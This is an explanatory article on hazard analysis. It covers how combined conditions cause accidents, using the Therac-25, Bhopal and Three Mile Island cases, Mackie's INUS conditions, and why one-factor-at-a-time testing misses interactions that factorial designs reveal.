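# Hazard analysis of complex systems: how combinations of conditions cause accidents and why single-factor tests miss them

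## What is a hazard, and how does it differ from a failure or an accident?

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for the conditions under which a system could do harm, and for the causes of those conditions, before anyone gets hurt. Aerospace engineers laid its foundations in the 1950s, when military aircraft and ballistic missiles grew too complex for older methods. Engineers now also apply it to chemical plants, medical devices, cars and software. In this field, the ordinary words "accident", "hazard" and "failure" have narrower, distinct meanings, and an engineer who confuses them will look for danger in the wrong place.

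### Accidents and hazards

Many of the definitions in use come from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines an accident as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. Losses other than deaths count too, such as pollution, wrecked equipment or a mission that returns no data, provided the people with a stake in the system find them unacceptable. She reproduces a list of accidents for a probe to an icy moon, which includes leaving microbes there that a later mission mistakes for native life. Under this definition, safety is the absence of accidents.

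A hazard comes earlier. It is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. A cloud of toxic gas from a chemical plant is a hazard. It becomes an accident only if there are people or buildings in its way, which depends on the wind and on where the town is. The logic is a conjunction:

**hazard AND surroundings ⇒ accident**

Whether a condition counts as part of the hazard or part of the environment depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system, and Leveson admits that this choice is arbitrary. She advises including whatever the designer can control. The designers of a chemical plant can control chemical releases but not the weather, so their hazard is the release. In air traffic control, the hazard is two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. Whether they then collide also depends on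 visibility and on how alert the pilots are.

Under this formula, a year without accidents shows only that the hazard and the bad surroundings never coincided. The hazard may still have been present all year.

That is possible because a hazard can last. Leveson lets engineers describe a hazard as an event (the release of a chemical) or as a condition (the chemical in the air), but a condition persists until another event changes it. Solvent vapour can remain in a closed storeroom for weeks without hurting anyone until someone walks in with a lit cigarette. During that time, anyone who knows about the vapour can air the room. *What is System Safety?*, a textbook chapter from the RVS research group in Bielefeld, gives this chance to act as the reason for identifying hazards. An operator who knows that a reactor is overheating can start the emergency cooling, and a driver who sees something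 on a collision course can at least slow down before hitting it.

### Why reliable systems can be unsafe

A system can be unsafe even when all its parts work. Leveson counts the assumption that working parts make a system safe among the most pervasive in engineering.

A failure is the inability of a part or a whole system to perform its intended function. Reliability is the probability that it will perform that function for a given time under given conditions. Both terms depend on requirements, so a part that meets its specification has not failed, however bad the result. For example, a car's brakes may work as specified, but the car can still hit the one in front if the driver brakes too late.

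NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example of an unsafe system made of reliable parts. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals in the leg sensors, which was normal. But the software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The lander crashed even though its legs worked and its software met its requirements.

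Unreliable behavior can also be safe. An operator who ignores the written procedure is, strictly speaking, unreliable, yet operators have prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure did not suit the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators followed their training, and Leveson cites the accident as a result of their doing so. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is greater.

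So failures and hazards can each occur without the other. An engine with a faulty fuel injector loses power, which is usually just annoying. A car going too fast for the conditions is dangerous even if every component works. An analyst who lists only the ways parts can break will include the faulty injector but overlook the excessive speed.

### How certain does the accident have to be?

Engineers agree on this outline but not on how closely a hazard must be linked to an accident. Under Leveson's 1995 definition, which Ladkin (1998) quotes and criticizes, a hazard together with other conditions in the environment "will lead inevitably to an accident". By 2011, in *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson had replaced "inevitably" with a description of the environment, so that a hazard leads to a loss under "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". Leveson and Thomas kept that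 wording in their handbook on STPA, a hazard analysis method that examines control and feedback.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the definition still uses the verb "will" and the 1995 text already based a hazard's severity on the most unfavourable state of the environment. The new wording removes the easy misreading that every hazard must end in an accident. A state *h* is a hazard if there is at least one realistic worst case *e* such that *h* AND *e* ⇒ accident. In any other environment, *h* may not lead to an accident.

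That test alone is too broad, because almost any state is dangerous in bad enough surroundings. For example, an airliner in flight can meet a fatal storm. Leveson therefore restricts hazards to states that the system should never be in. Being in flight is not a hazard under this definition, because an airliner has to fly.

Other definitions are looser. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an ..." causing death, injury, illness or damage (quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*). This definition uses "could" instead of "will" and leaves out the worst-case surroundings. Read literally, it includes the airliner in flight, which is Leveson's objection to all definitions of this kind. The wording may change, since a 2024 briefing by DeLuca listed both revising and cancelling the standard among the options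 before a Pentagon working group.

Carmakers use a narrower definition. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, restricts the term to dangers caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. That definition excludes a camera that works to specification but misses a pedestrian in fog. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers of that sort.

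Another definition, from the Bielefeld group's chapter *Definitions and Terminology*, is that a hazard is anything in the system or its environment that substantially raises the risk. This is closer to everyday speech. Ladkin's example is a football bouncing into the road with a child running after it, which any driver would call a hazard even though it isn't part of the car. The drawback is that someone has to decide what "substantially" means.

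Ladkin's more damaging criticism is about the order of events. He built a toy model with three counters, two for the system and one for its surroundings. Each counter can step from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Only one counter moves at a time, and every available step is equally likely. Both system counters start at 1, while the surroundings counter starts at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The loss occurs when the system counters read 1 and 2 and the surroundings counter reads 3. The system is in a hazard state under the 1995 definition when its counters read 1 and 2, because the accident then happens if the surroundings counter steps to 3.

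But the surroundings may get to 3 first. In that case the system moves straight from a state that is not a hazard into the accident. Ladkin calculated the probability of an accident by each route:

- through a hazard state: 5/81, or about 6%
- with no hazard state beforehand: 13/54, or about 24%

In this model, roughly four in five accidents happen without any prior hazard to detect. These proportions come from a toy model and are not estimates for real plants, but the order of events matters there too. Both conditions are present when the loss occurs, as the AND in the formula requires, but there is time to remove a hazard only if it arises before the bad surroundings do. If someone is already smoking in the storeroom when the solvent leaks, there is no time to air it out.

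### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account and is based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

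The machine had two modes. In electron mode it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. In X-ray mode the beam current was about 100 times greater, because the beam had to strike a metal target and then pass through a cone-shaped filter that absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The hazard in this design was an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position. If a patient was on the table at the time, the result was an accident.

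On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and went quickly through the remaining fields. The screen showed "beam ready". She turned the beam on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. Such stops were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she did not know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam came on again. He had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The low reading was false because the intense beam had saturated the chambers that measured the dose. He died five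 months later. On 11 April, another patient received a fatal overdose after the same sequence.

The problem depended on timing. After the operator entered a mode, the program took about 8 seconds to set the machine's bending magnets. During that time it made several passes through a delay routine, which checked for edits only while a certain flag was set. By mistake, the routine cleared the flag at the end of the first pass. If the operator changed the mode after that and returned the cursor to the bottom line before the 8 seconds were up, the part of the program that set the beam missed the change. Another part, running at the same time, detected it and moved the turntable. This left the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons, and the program had no check that the two agreed.

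Earlier machines of this type had electromechanical interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from starting when something is out of place. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Its older Therac-20 had the same software fault but kept the interlocks. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the same bug, which the students triggered by editing in unusual ways. The machine was unreliable but safe, because protective circuits kept the beam off each time.

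The comparison fits the vocabulary that engineers use for tests. A factor is something that can vary, and its levels are the values it takes. Here the factors are the edit and the interlock, with two levels each:

| | Hardware interlock (Therac-20) | No hardware interlock (Therac-25) |
|---|---|---|
| Software registers the edit | Normal treatment | Normal treatment |
| Software misses the edit | Beam stays off, fuse may trip | **Overdose** |

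Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. We score an overdose as 1 and any other outcome as 0. Starting from the top left, a missed edit alone adds 0, and so does removing the interlock alone. Both changes together add 1 instead of the 0 we would expect if their effects were additive, and that difference is the interaction. The two machines differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment, but Leveson and Turner state explicitly that the protective circuits were the reason the outcomes differed.

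The dangerous combination of conditions was hard to find, even for people who were looking for it. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. Afterwards, two AECL engineers tested it for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction, and an outside firm found no electrical fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause after the second overdose by working through the keystrokes with the operator. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the malfunction. AECL could not repeat his result until he explained that the keystrokes had to be entered quickly.

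No hardware failed. The software did not do what everyone assumed it would, so it failed by the usual definition, although a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that there was apparently no written specification to judge it against. Leveson and Turner think the case is untypical because most computer-related accidents, they write, come from mistakes in the requirements (as with the Mars lander) rather than from coding errors. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL had left out programming errors and assumed that a computer goes wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

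The quick edit explains only the two Tyler overdoses. In January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a different timing fault let the beam come on while the turntable was in a position meant only for using a light to align the patient. A man due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Leveson and Turner could not establish which software errors, if any, caused the three overdoses of 1985.

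After the Tyler accidents, AECL first wrote to hospitals, telling them to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. This removed one of the conditions, the quick edit, but the FDA rejected the letter because it explained neither the defect nor the danger. Disabling the key would not have prevented the overdose at Yakima, where the fault was unrelated to it. AECL's permanent changes included a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts the beam off after a single abnormal pulse. The circuit responds to the hazardous beam itself, whichever bug produced it. The changes were not yet in place when the Yakima overdose happened in January 1987. According to an AECL quality assurance manager, the planned hardware and software changes would have prevented that overdose as well.

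## Do serious accidents need several conditions at once?

The Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler required both an edit that the software missed and a machine without hardware interlocks. Many safety researchers think serious accidents usually need several conditions at once. This claim can easily become trivial, since every event depends on countless conditions. The philosopher J. L. Mackie stated it more exactly, using the example of a house fire.

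### Mackie's house fire

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts blaming a house fire on a short circuit. He argues they mean that the short circuit was one of a set of conditions that were enough together to cause the fire, and that the others would not have been enough without it. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

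Let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material and C a well-placed sprinkler. Then:

**fire ⇔ (A AND B AND not-C) OR (D AND E AND F) OR …**

Each bracket is a minimal sufficient condition, meaning it is enough for a fire and has no superfluous parts. A is an INUS condition because it is not enough alone, the rest of its bracket is not enough without it, and other brackets are also enough for a fire. The "necessary" in INUS applies only within the bracket. "Non-redundant" is a clearer word, and *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) reports that Mackie's 1974 version uses it.

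Someone who blames this fire on the short circuit is usually making four claims: the short circuit is part of a set of conditions that together are enough to start a fire, it happened, the other conditions in that set were also present, and no set without the short circuit was complete. The fourth claim can be false. If lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw, two sets are complete, and Mackie grants that we would hesitate to call either the lightning or the cigarette the cause.

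The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed patients through more than one combination of conditions. In one, an operator edited the treatment settings quickly, a software bug missed the edit, the machine had no independent hardware cut-off, and a patient was on the table. The Yakima overdose involved a different bug but the same missing cut-off. A condition that appears in many combinations is a good one to remove, because removing it prevents every accident that depends on it.

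### Choosing a root cause

If an accident needed every condition in a combination, there is no logical reason to single one out as the "root cause", as accident reports often do. Leveson (2004) similarly objected that an investigator can always add earlier events to the chain of events, so the root cause depends on where the investigator decides to stop.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson uses the example of the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had asked for an approach that used the Rozo radio beacon. One of them typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected the Romeo beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for the error. Among them are that the captain did not have the other pilot check the entry, and that the printed chart identified Rozo as "R" while the computer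 needed all four letters. The computer also gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers, and no worldwide standard covered navigation databases. Each explanation is plausible, and Leveson thinks the choice among them may tell us more about the investigators than about the crash, since those who want someone to blame tend to stop when they reach a suitable person.

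We can call a condition the cause only if it was present and made a difference to the accident. Which of these conditions we choose depends on our purpose. A court wants to know who broke a duty, while an engineer wants the condition that is cheapest to change or that appears in the most bracketed combinations.

### Why the conditions come together

Mackie's formula does not explain why all the conditions in a bracket should occur at the same time. Safety researchers have offered several explanations.

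After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that blames serious accidents on the design of certain systems (*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, 1981). *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties on which the theory rests. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. In a system with both, small faults combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the result negative synergy, in which "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand". He thought such accidents were impossible to prevent because safety devices themselves add complexity, so he called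 them "normal".

James Reason, a British psychologist, compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are slips by the people at the controls. Others are what he called latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which can go unnoticed for years. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) prints his diagram directly after an older one, Heinrich's row of falling dominoes. In both diagrams, harm travels along a line and an intact barrier would stop it.

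Leveson rejects the linear model of accidents and treats safety as a problem of control, a view she restates in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). On her account, a loss occurs when interactions between people, machines and surroundings break a safety constraint, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. This can happen without any part failing, as the Mars Polar Lander showed. In the Swiss cheese model, by contrast, a hole is a defect in a particular defence, so an analyst who looks only for holes could overlook an accident in which every part did its job.

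The sharpest disagreement is over prevention. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but think he reached his pessimistic conclusion because he considered only one remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also use less dangerous materials or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. This is a good answer to the claim that such accidents "cannot be prevented", although loosening the coupling can make a system less efficient, and efficiency is often why designers chose tight coupling.

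Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how defences can weaken over time. People at every level look for ways to save money and effort, and in a plant with several defences, weakening one of them usually has no visible effect. So the plant drifts towards the limit of safe operation without anyone deciding to take it there. Rasmussen wrote in a 1997 paper, which Leveson quotes, that "a quite normal variation in somebody's behavior can then release an accident".

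### Bhopal, 1984

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India, belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about a tonne of water got into a tank holding 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The tank heated up, its safety valve opened, and gas escaped over the city for about two hours. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (Fiona Macleod and Richard Shone, Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024) gives the Indian government's figures of 15,248 people killed and 554,895 injured.

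The Bhopal plant had many safeguards. The table draws on Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarizes Union Carbide's own investigation, and on Macleod's later account.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, to slow any reaction | Off since June; tank at 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction in the tank | Disconnected |
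| Slip blinds (metal plates inserted into pipes) | Keep washing water out of the tanks | Not fitted |
| Scrubber | Neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October; started by hand during the release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service, with a section of pipe missing |
| Water spray | Knock down escaping gas | Did not reach the outlet, about 30 metres up |

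The operators' pressure gauge did not help them in time. The tank was at 1.1 bar at 10.20 p.m. The shift changed at 10.45, and at 11 the gauge read 1.7 bar. The new operator took this as normal because the normal range was 1.1 to 2.7 bar. Only the rise was alarming, and it is not known whether he knew the earlier reading. Shortly after midnight the needle reached the top of the scale.

The breakdowns of these safeguards were linked. If they had been independent, it would have been an extraordinary coincidence for so many safeguards to be out on one night. When managers shut down the refrigeration in June, the tank became warmer than the alarm's setting, so the alarm was useless too. When MIC production stopped in October, staff put the scrubber on standby, although the tank was still full. The plant was losing money and was due to close for good on 31 December. Some maintenance workers had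 lost their jobs, other experienced staff had left, and operators without full training in the MIC section had replaced them. Macleod points out that the night shift no longer had a maintenance crew, whose job was to fit the slip blinds.

Some of the dependence between safeguards was built into the equipment. An analysis from the Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019), a charity for survivors, found that the failure of one circulation pump would have defeated seven of them.

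Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace another group of conditions to attempts to save money and work around faulty pumps:

1. The subsidiary built the tanks' vent pipes from carbon steel, which is cheaper than stainless steel but rusts. This seemed acceptable because a constant flow of nitrogen would keep moist air out.
2. The pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks were unreliable, so staff began to push it out with nitrogen pressure. To build up the pressure they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the protective flow. The pipes rusted.
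3. Rust turns MIC vapour into a solid that clogs pipes and keeps valves from closing fully. Staff began to wash it out with water, the one substance that had to stay away from the tanks.
4. The clogged vents also upset the distillation, so the last batch of MIC went into the tank with 12–16% chloroform instead of the permitted 0.5%. And because the vent valve leaked, the tank would not hold pressure, and staff could not empty it.

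The workaround helps to explain the water, the leaking valves, the contamination and the full tank, so multiplying the separate odds of these conditions would have given far too low an estimate of the risk.

How the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide's consultants concluded that someone had deliberately connected a hose to the tank, while the Indian government's scientists blamed the company's negligence. Bloch thinks that operators were trying to wash the leaking vent valve directly above the tank and relied on a second valve, which was also clogged and let the water through. Macleod finds this convincing but accepts that the exact route may never be known. Whether it was sabotage is a question of fact, but the two official investigations agreed about the missing blinds, the alarms, the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare, so much of their disagreement over the root cause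 was about which of these conditions to stress. Compensation was also at stake. According to a 1986 press report that Macleod quotes, Indian government lawyers feared that a finding of shared blame would reduce it.

Mackie's test also prevents overcounting. A broken safeguard counts as one of the combined conditions only if a working one would have prevented the accident. Macleod thinks that even a fully working scrubber would probably have been overwhelmed, and nobody knows whether the flare would have coped. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time, but it would not necessarily have stopped it. So not every failed safeguard is a proven cause. The amount stored in the tank has a stronger claim to be a cause than most of them, because a small stock could not have released some 30 tonnes of gas.

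Leveson also argues, following Rasmussen, that something else would have set off the Bhopal disaster if the slip blinds had been in place, and she notes that a similar leak the year before had done far less harm. Her argument is persuasive for a plant that runs for years in that condition, but there is reason to doubt it here. This plant had less than a month left, and after the accident the staff used up the remaining MIC by 22 December. With the blinds in place, the plant might just have avoided a disaster.

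### Hindsight and single causes

The most obvious objection to this idea is that it is trivial, because every event has endless necessary conditions and an investigator who looks back will always find several. In Mackie's extreme example, the house fire could happen only if a nuclear explosion did not destroy the Earth just after the short circuit.

Mackie answers that we look for causes within a "causal field", a background we hold fixed. Suppose a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may be the cause if we ask why he has it now and did not have it before, but it can't be if we ask why he has it when other exposed men do not, because they were all exposed. Mackie admits that it is largely arbitrary whether a feature counts as a condition or as part of the field. Leveson says much the same about the boundary of a system.

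For engineers, a natural field is the plant running as its designers intended. An accident may need only one departure from that state, and Mackie's formula allows for this because a bracket can have a single member. The loose zirconium at the Fermi reactor is close to such a case, and Perrow calls accidents with a single, limited source "very plentiful". He also concedes that a normal accident may start from one fault, if that fault sets off others that nobody expected.

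Serious accidents in well-protected plants mostly happen when several things go wrong, partly because the protection is designed to handle single failures. Designers of nuclear plants, for example, plan for one major failure at a time and provide a backup for it. Perrow quotes another author to the effect that practically all past reactor accidents had involved several failures. Where there is no second barrier, one fault is enough to cause a serious accident.

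People warned about some of the dangers at Bhopal before the accident, not just in hindsight. A safety audit by the parent company in May 1982 identified the potential for toxic releases from the MIC storage area. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, repeatedly warned that the factory was drifting into danger, but Macleod and Shone write that people ignored him.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

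Perrow's main example, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, has also been criticized. On 28 March 1979, a minor fault in the plant's water system led to a shutdown. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed because it showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Pressure was falling in the reactor but rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates it. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core was badly damaged. The computer printout that might have shown them their mistake was at one point an hour and a half behind.

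Perrow considered this combination incomprehensible at the time and impossible to foresee. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins disagrees. He attributes the accident to ordinary management failures, especially failures to pass on information, and argues that Perrow's theory fits few accidents and does not fit this one. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he adds that the theory's concepts are too vague to determine which accidents it covers.

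Perrow's own article contains some of the best evidence for Hopkins's view. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the cooling water. They found the fault in time, partly because the reactor was running at only 9% of capacity. A company engineer investigated and proposed a warning to every plant with this equipment. His memo stalled in the customer service department, and the company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

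Perrow replies that the warning stands out only in retrospect. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 incident reports a year, and experts at the manufacturer had held the memo back because they feared that following it would overfill the pressurizer. Their fear had some basis. When the company issued the new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant, and the company revised them to be closer to the old ones.

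That makes it hard to say what the operators should have been told, but it doesn't make the accident unforeseeable. Davis-Besse was especially relevant among thousands of reports because it involved the same valve and the same mistake, and the manufacturer's own engineers had understood the danger. Hopkins makes the stronger case about whether anyone could have prevented the accident. But his explanation does not reduce it to a single cause, because the stuck valve, the misleading indicator and the reduced cooling still had to occur together. The lost memo helps to explain why nobody had removed one of these conditions beforehand.

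## Why does testing one factor at a time miss combinations?

If an accident needs several conditions at once, a test can reveal it only by combining those conditions. The most natural way to test, changing one factor at a time, keeps them apart. An engineer starts from a normal setting, changes one thing, notes the result, and changes it back before moving on to the next. This method is appealing because any difference in the result must come from the one thing that changed.

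### Ten switches

Suppose a system has ten factors, each either off or on, and its baseline is the normal state in which all ten are off. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. One-factor-at-a-time testing covers 11 of them, the baseline and the ten settings with exactly one factor on.

Ten factors form 45 pairs. Each pair has four settings (both off, only the first on, only the second on, both on), which makes 180 in all. The 11 runs include the first three settings of every pair, or 135, and miss the 45 with both factors on. Ten factors also form 120 groups of three with eight settings each, or 960 in all. The 11 runs cover only half of these, compared with three-quarters of the settings for pairs.

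Suppose a fault occurs whenever factors 3 and 7 are both on. It is present in 256 of the 1,024 settings, a quarter of them, but in none of the 11 tests. Repeating the tests does not help, since they cover the same 11 settings each time. An engineer who tested 11 of the 1,024 settings at random would have about a 96% chance of hitting the fault.

The combinations that the tests miss depend on the baseline. If every factor were normally on, the tests would cover every pair with both factors on but would never turn two factors off together.

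### Measuring an interaction

To find out whether two factors interact, the engineer needs a fourth run, with both changes made. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, gave the usual formulas. Let *o* be the result at the baseline, *a* and *b* the results with one change each, and *ab* the result with both (a single measurement, not a product). Then:

- **main effect of A = ½[(ab − b) + (a − o)]**
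- **main effect of B = ½[(ab − a) + (b − o)]**
- **interaction = ½[(ab − b) − (a − o)]**

A factor's main effect is the average of its effects at the two settings of the other factor. The interaction is half the difference between those two effects.

As an invented example, a computer server has a processor that must stay below 80°C:

| | Both fans running | One fan stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Light workload | 60°C | 61°C |
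| Heavy workload | 62°C | **95°C** |

A heavy workload alone adds only 2°C, because the fans speed up. A stopped fan alone adds only 1°C, because the other fan speeds up. Someone who tested the changes separately would expect both together to add 3°C, bringing the temperature to 63°C. But both changes draw on the same spare cooling, and together they use all of it.

The workload's main effect is ½(34 + 2) = 18°C, the fan's is ½(33 + 1) = 17°C, and the interaction is ½(34 − 2) = 16°C. The surprise of 32°C is twice the interaction because of the ½ in the formula. Yates included the ½ so that all three quantities would be equally precise. On his scale, the interaction in the Therac-25 table is ½ instead of 1.

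The formulas count any departure from simple addition as an interaction, and Yates points out that this is the statistician's assumption, not a property of the data. If two changes each double a failure rate and together quadruple it, the formulas give an interaction, but someone who thinks in multiples would see none. This hardly matters for a safety limit, because 95°C is too hot whether the effects are measured as differences or as multiples.

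### How the baseline can mislead

If testing instead starts with a heavy workload and a stopped fan, the factors that seemed trivial appear to have large effects. Restarting the fan cools the processor by 33°C, and lightening the workload cools it by 34°C.

Yates found a similar pattern in a real trial of fertilizers on peas. These are the total yields from six plots of each kind, in pounds:

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen | Gain from nitrogen |
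|---|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 | 47.8 |
| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 | 19.6 |

If the experimenter had routinely given potash to every plot, nitrogen would have seemed to do little, a conclusion Yates calls "a seriously erroneous judgment". He cautions that the interaction in this trial was small enough to be due to chance, so the true gain from nitrogen may be the same with and without potash.

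A different baseline can reverse an effect. Suppose opening an outside vent cools a room by 6°C on a cold day and warms it by 6°C on a hot one. An engineer who tests only in winter will recommend opening the vent to prevent overheating. The main effect is also misleading, because the two results average to zero.

### Fisher's case for changing several things at once

In 1926 Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in Britain, recommended trying every combination of the factors in an experiment, a design statisticians now call a factorial experiment. He disagreed with the station's director, Sir John Russell, who had advised changing one thing at a time. Russell wrote in the same journal that "only one question should be asked at a time", as quoted by Speed (1990) in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*. Fisher (1926) wrote in *The arrangement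 of field experiments* that Nature "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed".

Testing one factor at a time misses interactions, which appear only when factors are varied together. Yates imagines two researchers, one comparing varieties of a new crop and the other comparing fertilizers. After three years the first announces that a different variety is best, which casts doubt on every fertilizer trial, since they all used the old variety. The second replies that the variety trials used the wrong fertilizer. Neither can show that the other's results still hold.

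Fisher's other reason for varying factors together was that it takes fewer plots to get equally good comparisons. Suppose a farmer wants to test nitrogen, phosphate and potash on eight plots. A factorial experiment uses each of the eight combinations once. Four plots get nitrogen and four do not, so the farmer compares four with four, and the same eight plots give an equally good comparison for phosphate and for potash. If the farmer changes one factor at a time, the eight plots are divided into two untreated plots and two for each fertilizer, so every comparison is two against two. Comparing four with four this way would take 16 plots.

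In real fields, a larger design loses some of this advantage because it must cover more varied soil. For three fertilizers at three levels on 54 plots, Yates assumed that the added soil variation would double the error variance and still found the factorial design 50% more efficient.

Speed notes that when Fisher published his argument, he could not have pointed to one successful factorial experiment. These experiments have since become common in most applied sciences.

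### Fractional designs and aliasing

A full factorial design tests every combination, so each added on/off factor doubles the number of runs, and ten factors need 1,024. Fractional designs use a carefully chosen subset of those runs. For ten factors, Chemical Processing's *Scientific Method* gives 20 runs for a design good enough to screen main effects and 56 for one that can also estimate the interaction of each pair. The larger design needs at least 56 runs because it estimates 56 numbers: an overall average, ten main effects and 45 interactions.

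The price is aliasing, which means that the remaining runs cannot separate certain effects from each other. Let us add a third factor to the server, a new dust filter that in fact makes no difference to the temperature. The full design has eight runs, but the engineer can afford only four:

| Workload | Fans | Filter | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Both running | New | 60°C |
| Heavy | Both running | Old | 62°C |
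| Light | One stopped | Old | 61°C |
| Heavy | One stopped | New | 95°C |

No calculation from these four runs can separate the filter's effect from the interaction between workload and fans, even though each factor takes each of its levels twice. The filter is new only when the other two factors are both at their baseline or both changed. The runs with the new filter average 77.5°C and those with the old one 61.5°C, so the filter appears to add 16°C, but that difference is the interaction. The other four runs would separate the two effects, because in them the new filter would appear to cool the processor by 16°C, and the two estimates average to zero.

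With more factors and more runs, statisticians can design experiments in which main effects are aliased only with interactions of three or more factors, which they usually assume are small. That assumption is reasonable for crop yields but risky in hazard analysis, where a three-factor interaction may be what the engineer is looking for.

Although the averages pointed to the wrong part, the four-run plan did produce the 95°C reading, so anyone who looked at the individual results would have seen the danger. Individual results matter especially in software testing. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker point out in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* that classical experiments have few factors and measure a quantity that interactions raise or lower. A program may have many factors, it passes or fails, and an interaction changes the path it takes through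 the code. Software testers therefore care less about estimating averages than about making each combination occur at least once, which is the purpose of the test lists called covering arrays.

### When one change at a time is reasonable

If the factors do not interact, their effects add up, and 11 runs are the fewest that can measure a baseline and ten effects. The engineer cannot tell from those runs whether the factors interact, so he or she needs an independent reason to believe they do not, such as knowledge of the physics.

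Very expensive runs are another good reason to keep an experiment simple. Someone who can afford only a dozen crash tests cannot run a 56-run design. Simple comparisons are also less affected by mishaps. Yates warned that losing part of one block of plots can upset the results of a whole repetition of a complicated design, and he advised against very complex experiments where such losses are likely.

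An engineer who wants a better design, and does not need to know the size of every effect, can change one factor at a time and keep each change that helps before trying the next. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared this adaptive method with a standard type of fractional design in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, using data from 27 published factorial experiments. The expected gains depended on how large the random errors were and how strongly the factors interacted. The adaptive method tests some combinations because it keeps earlier changes, but it keeps only those that improve the results, so it tends to move away from dangerous combinations.

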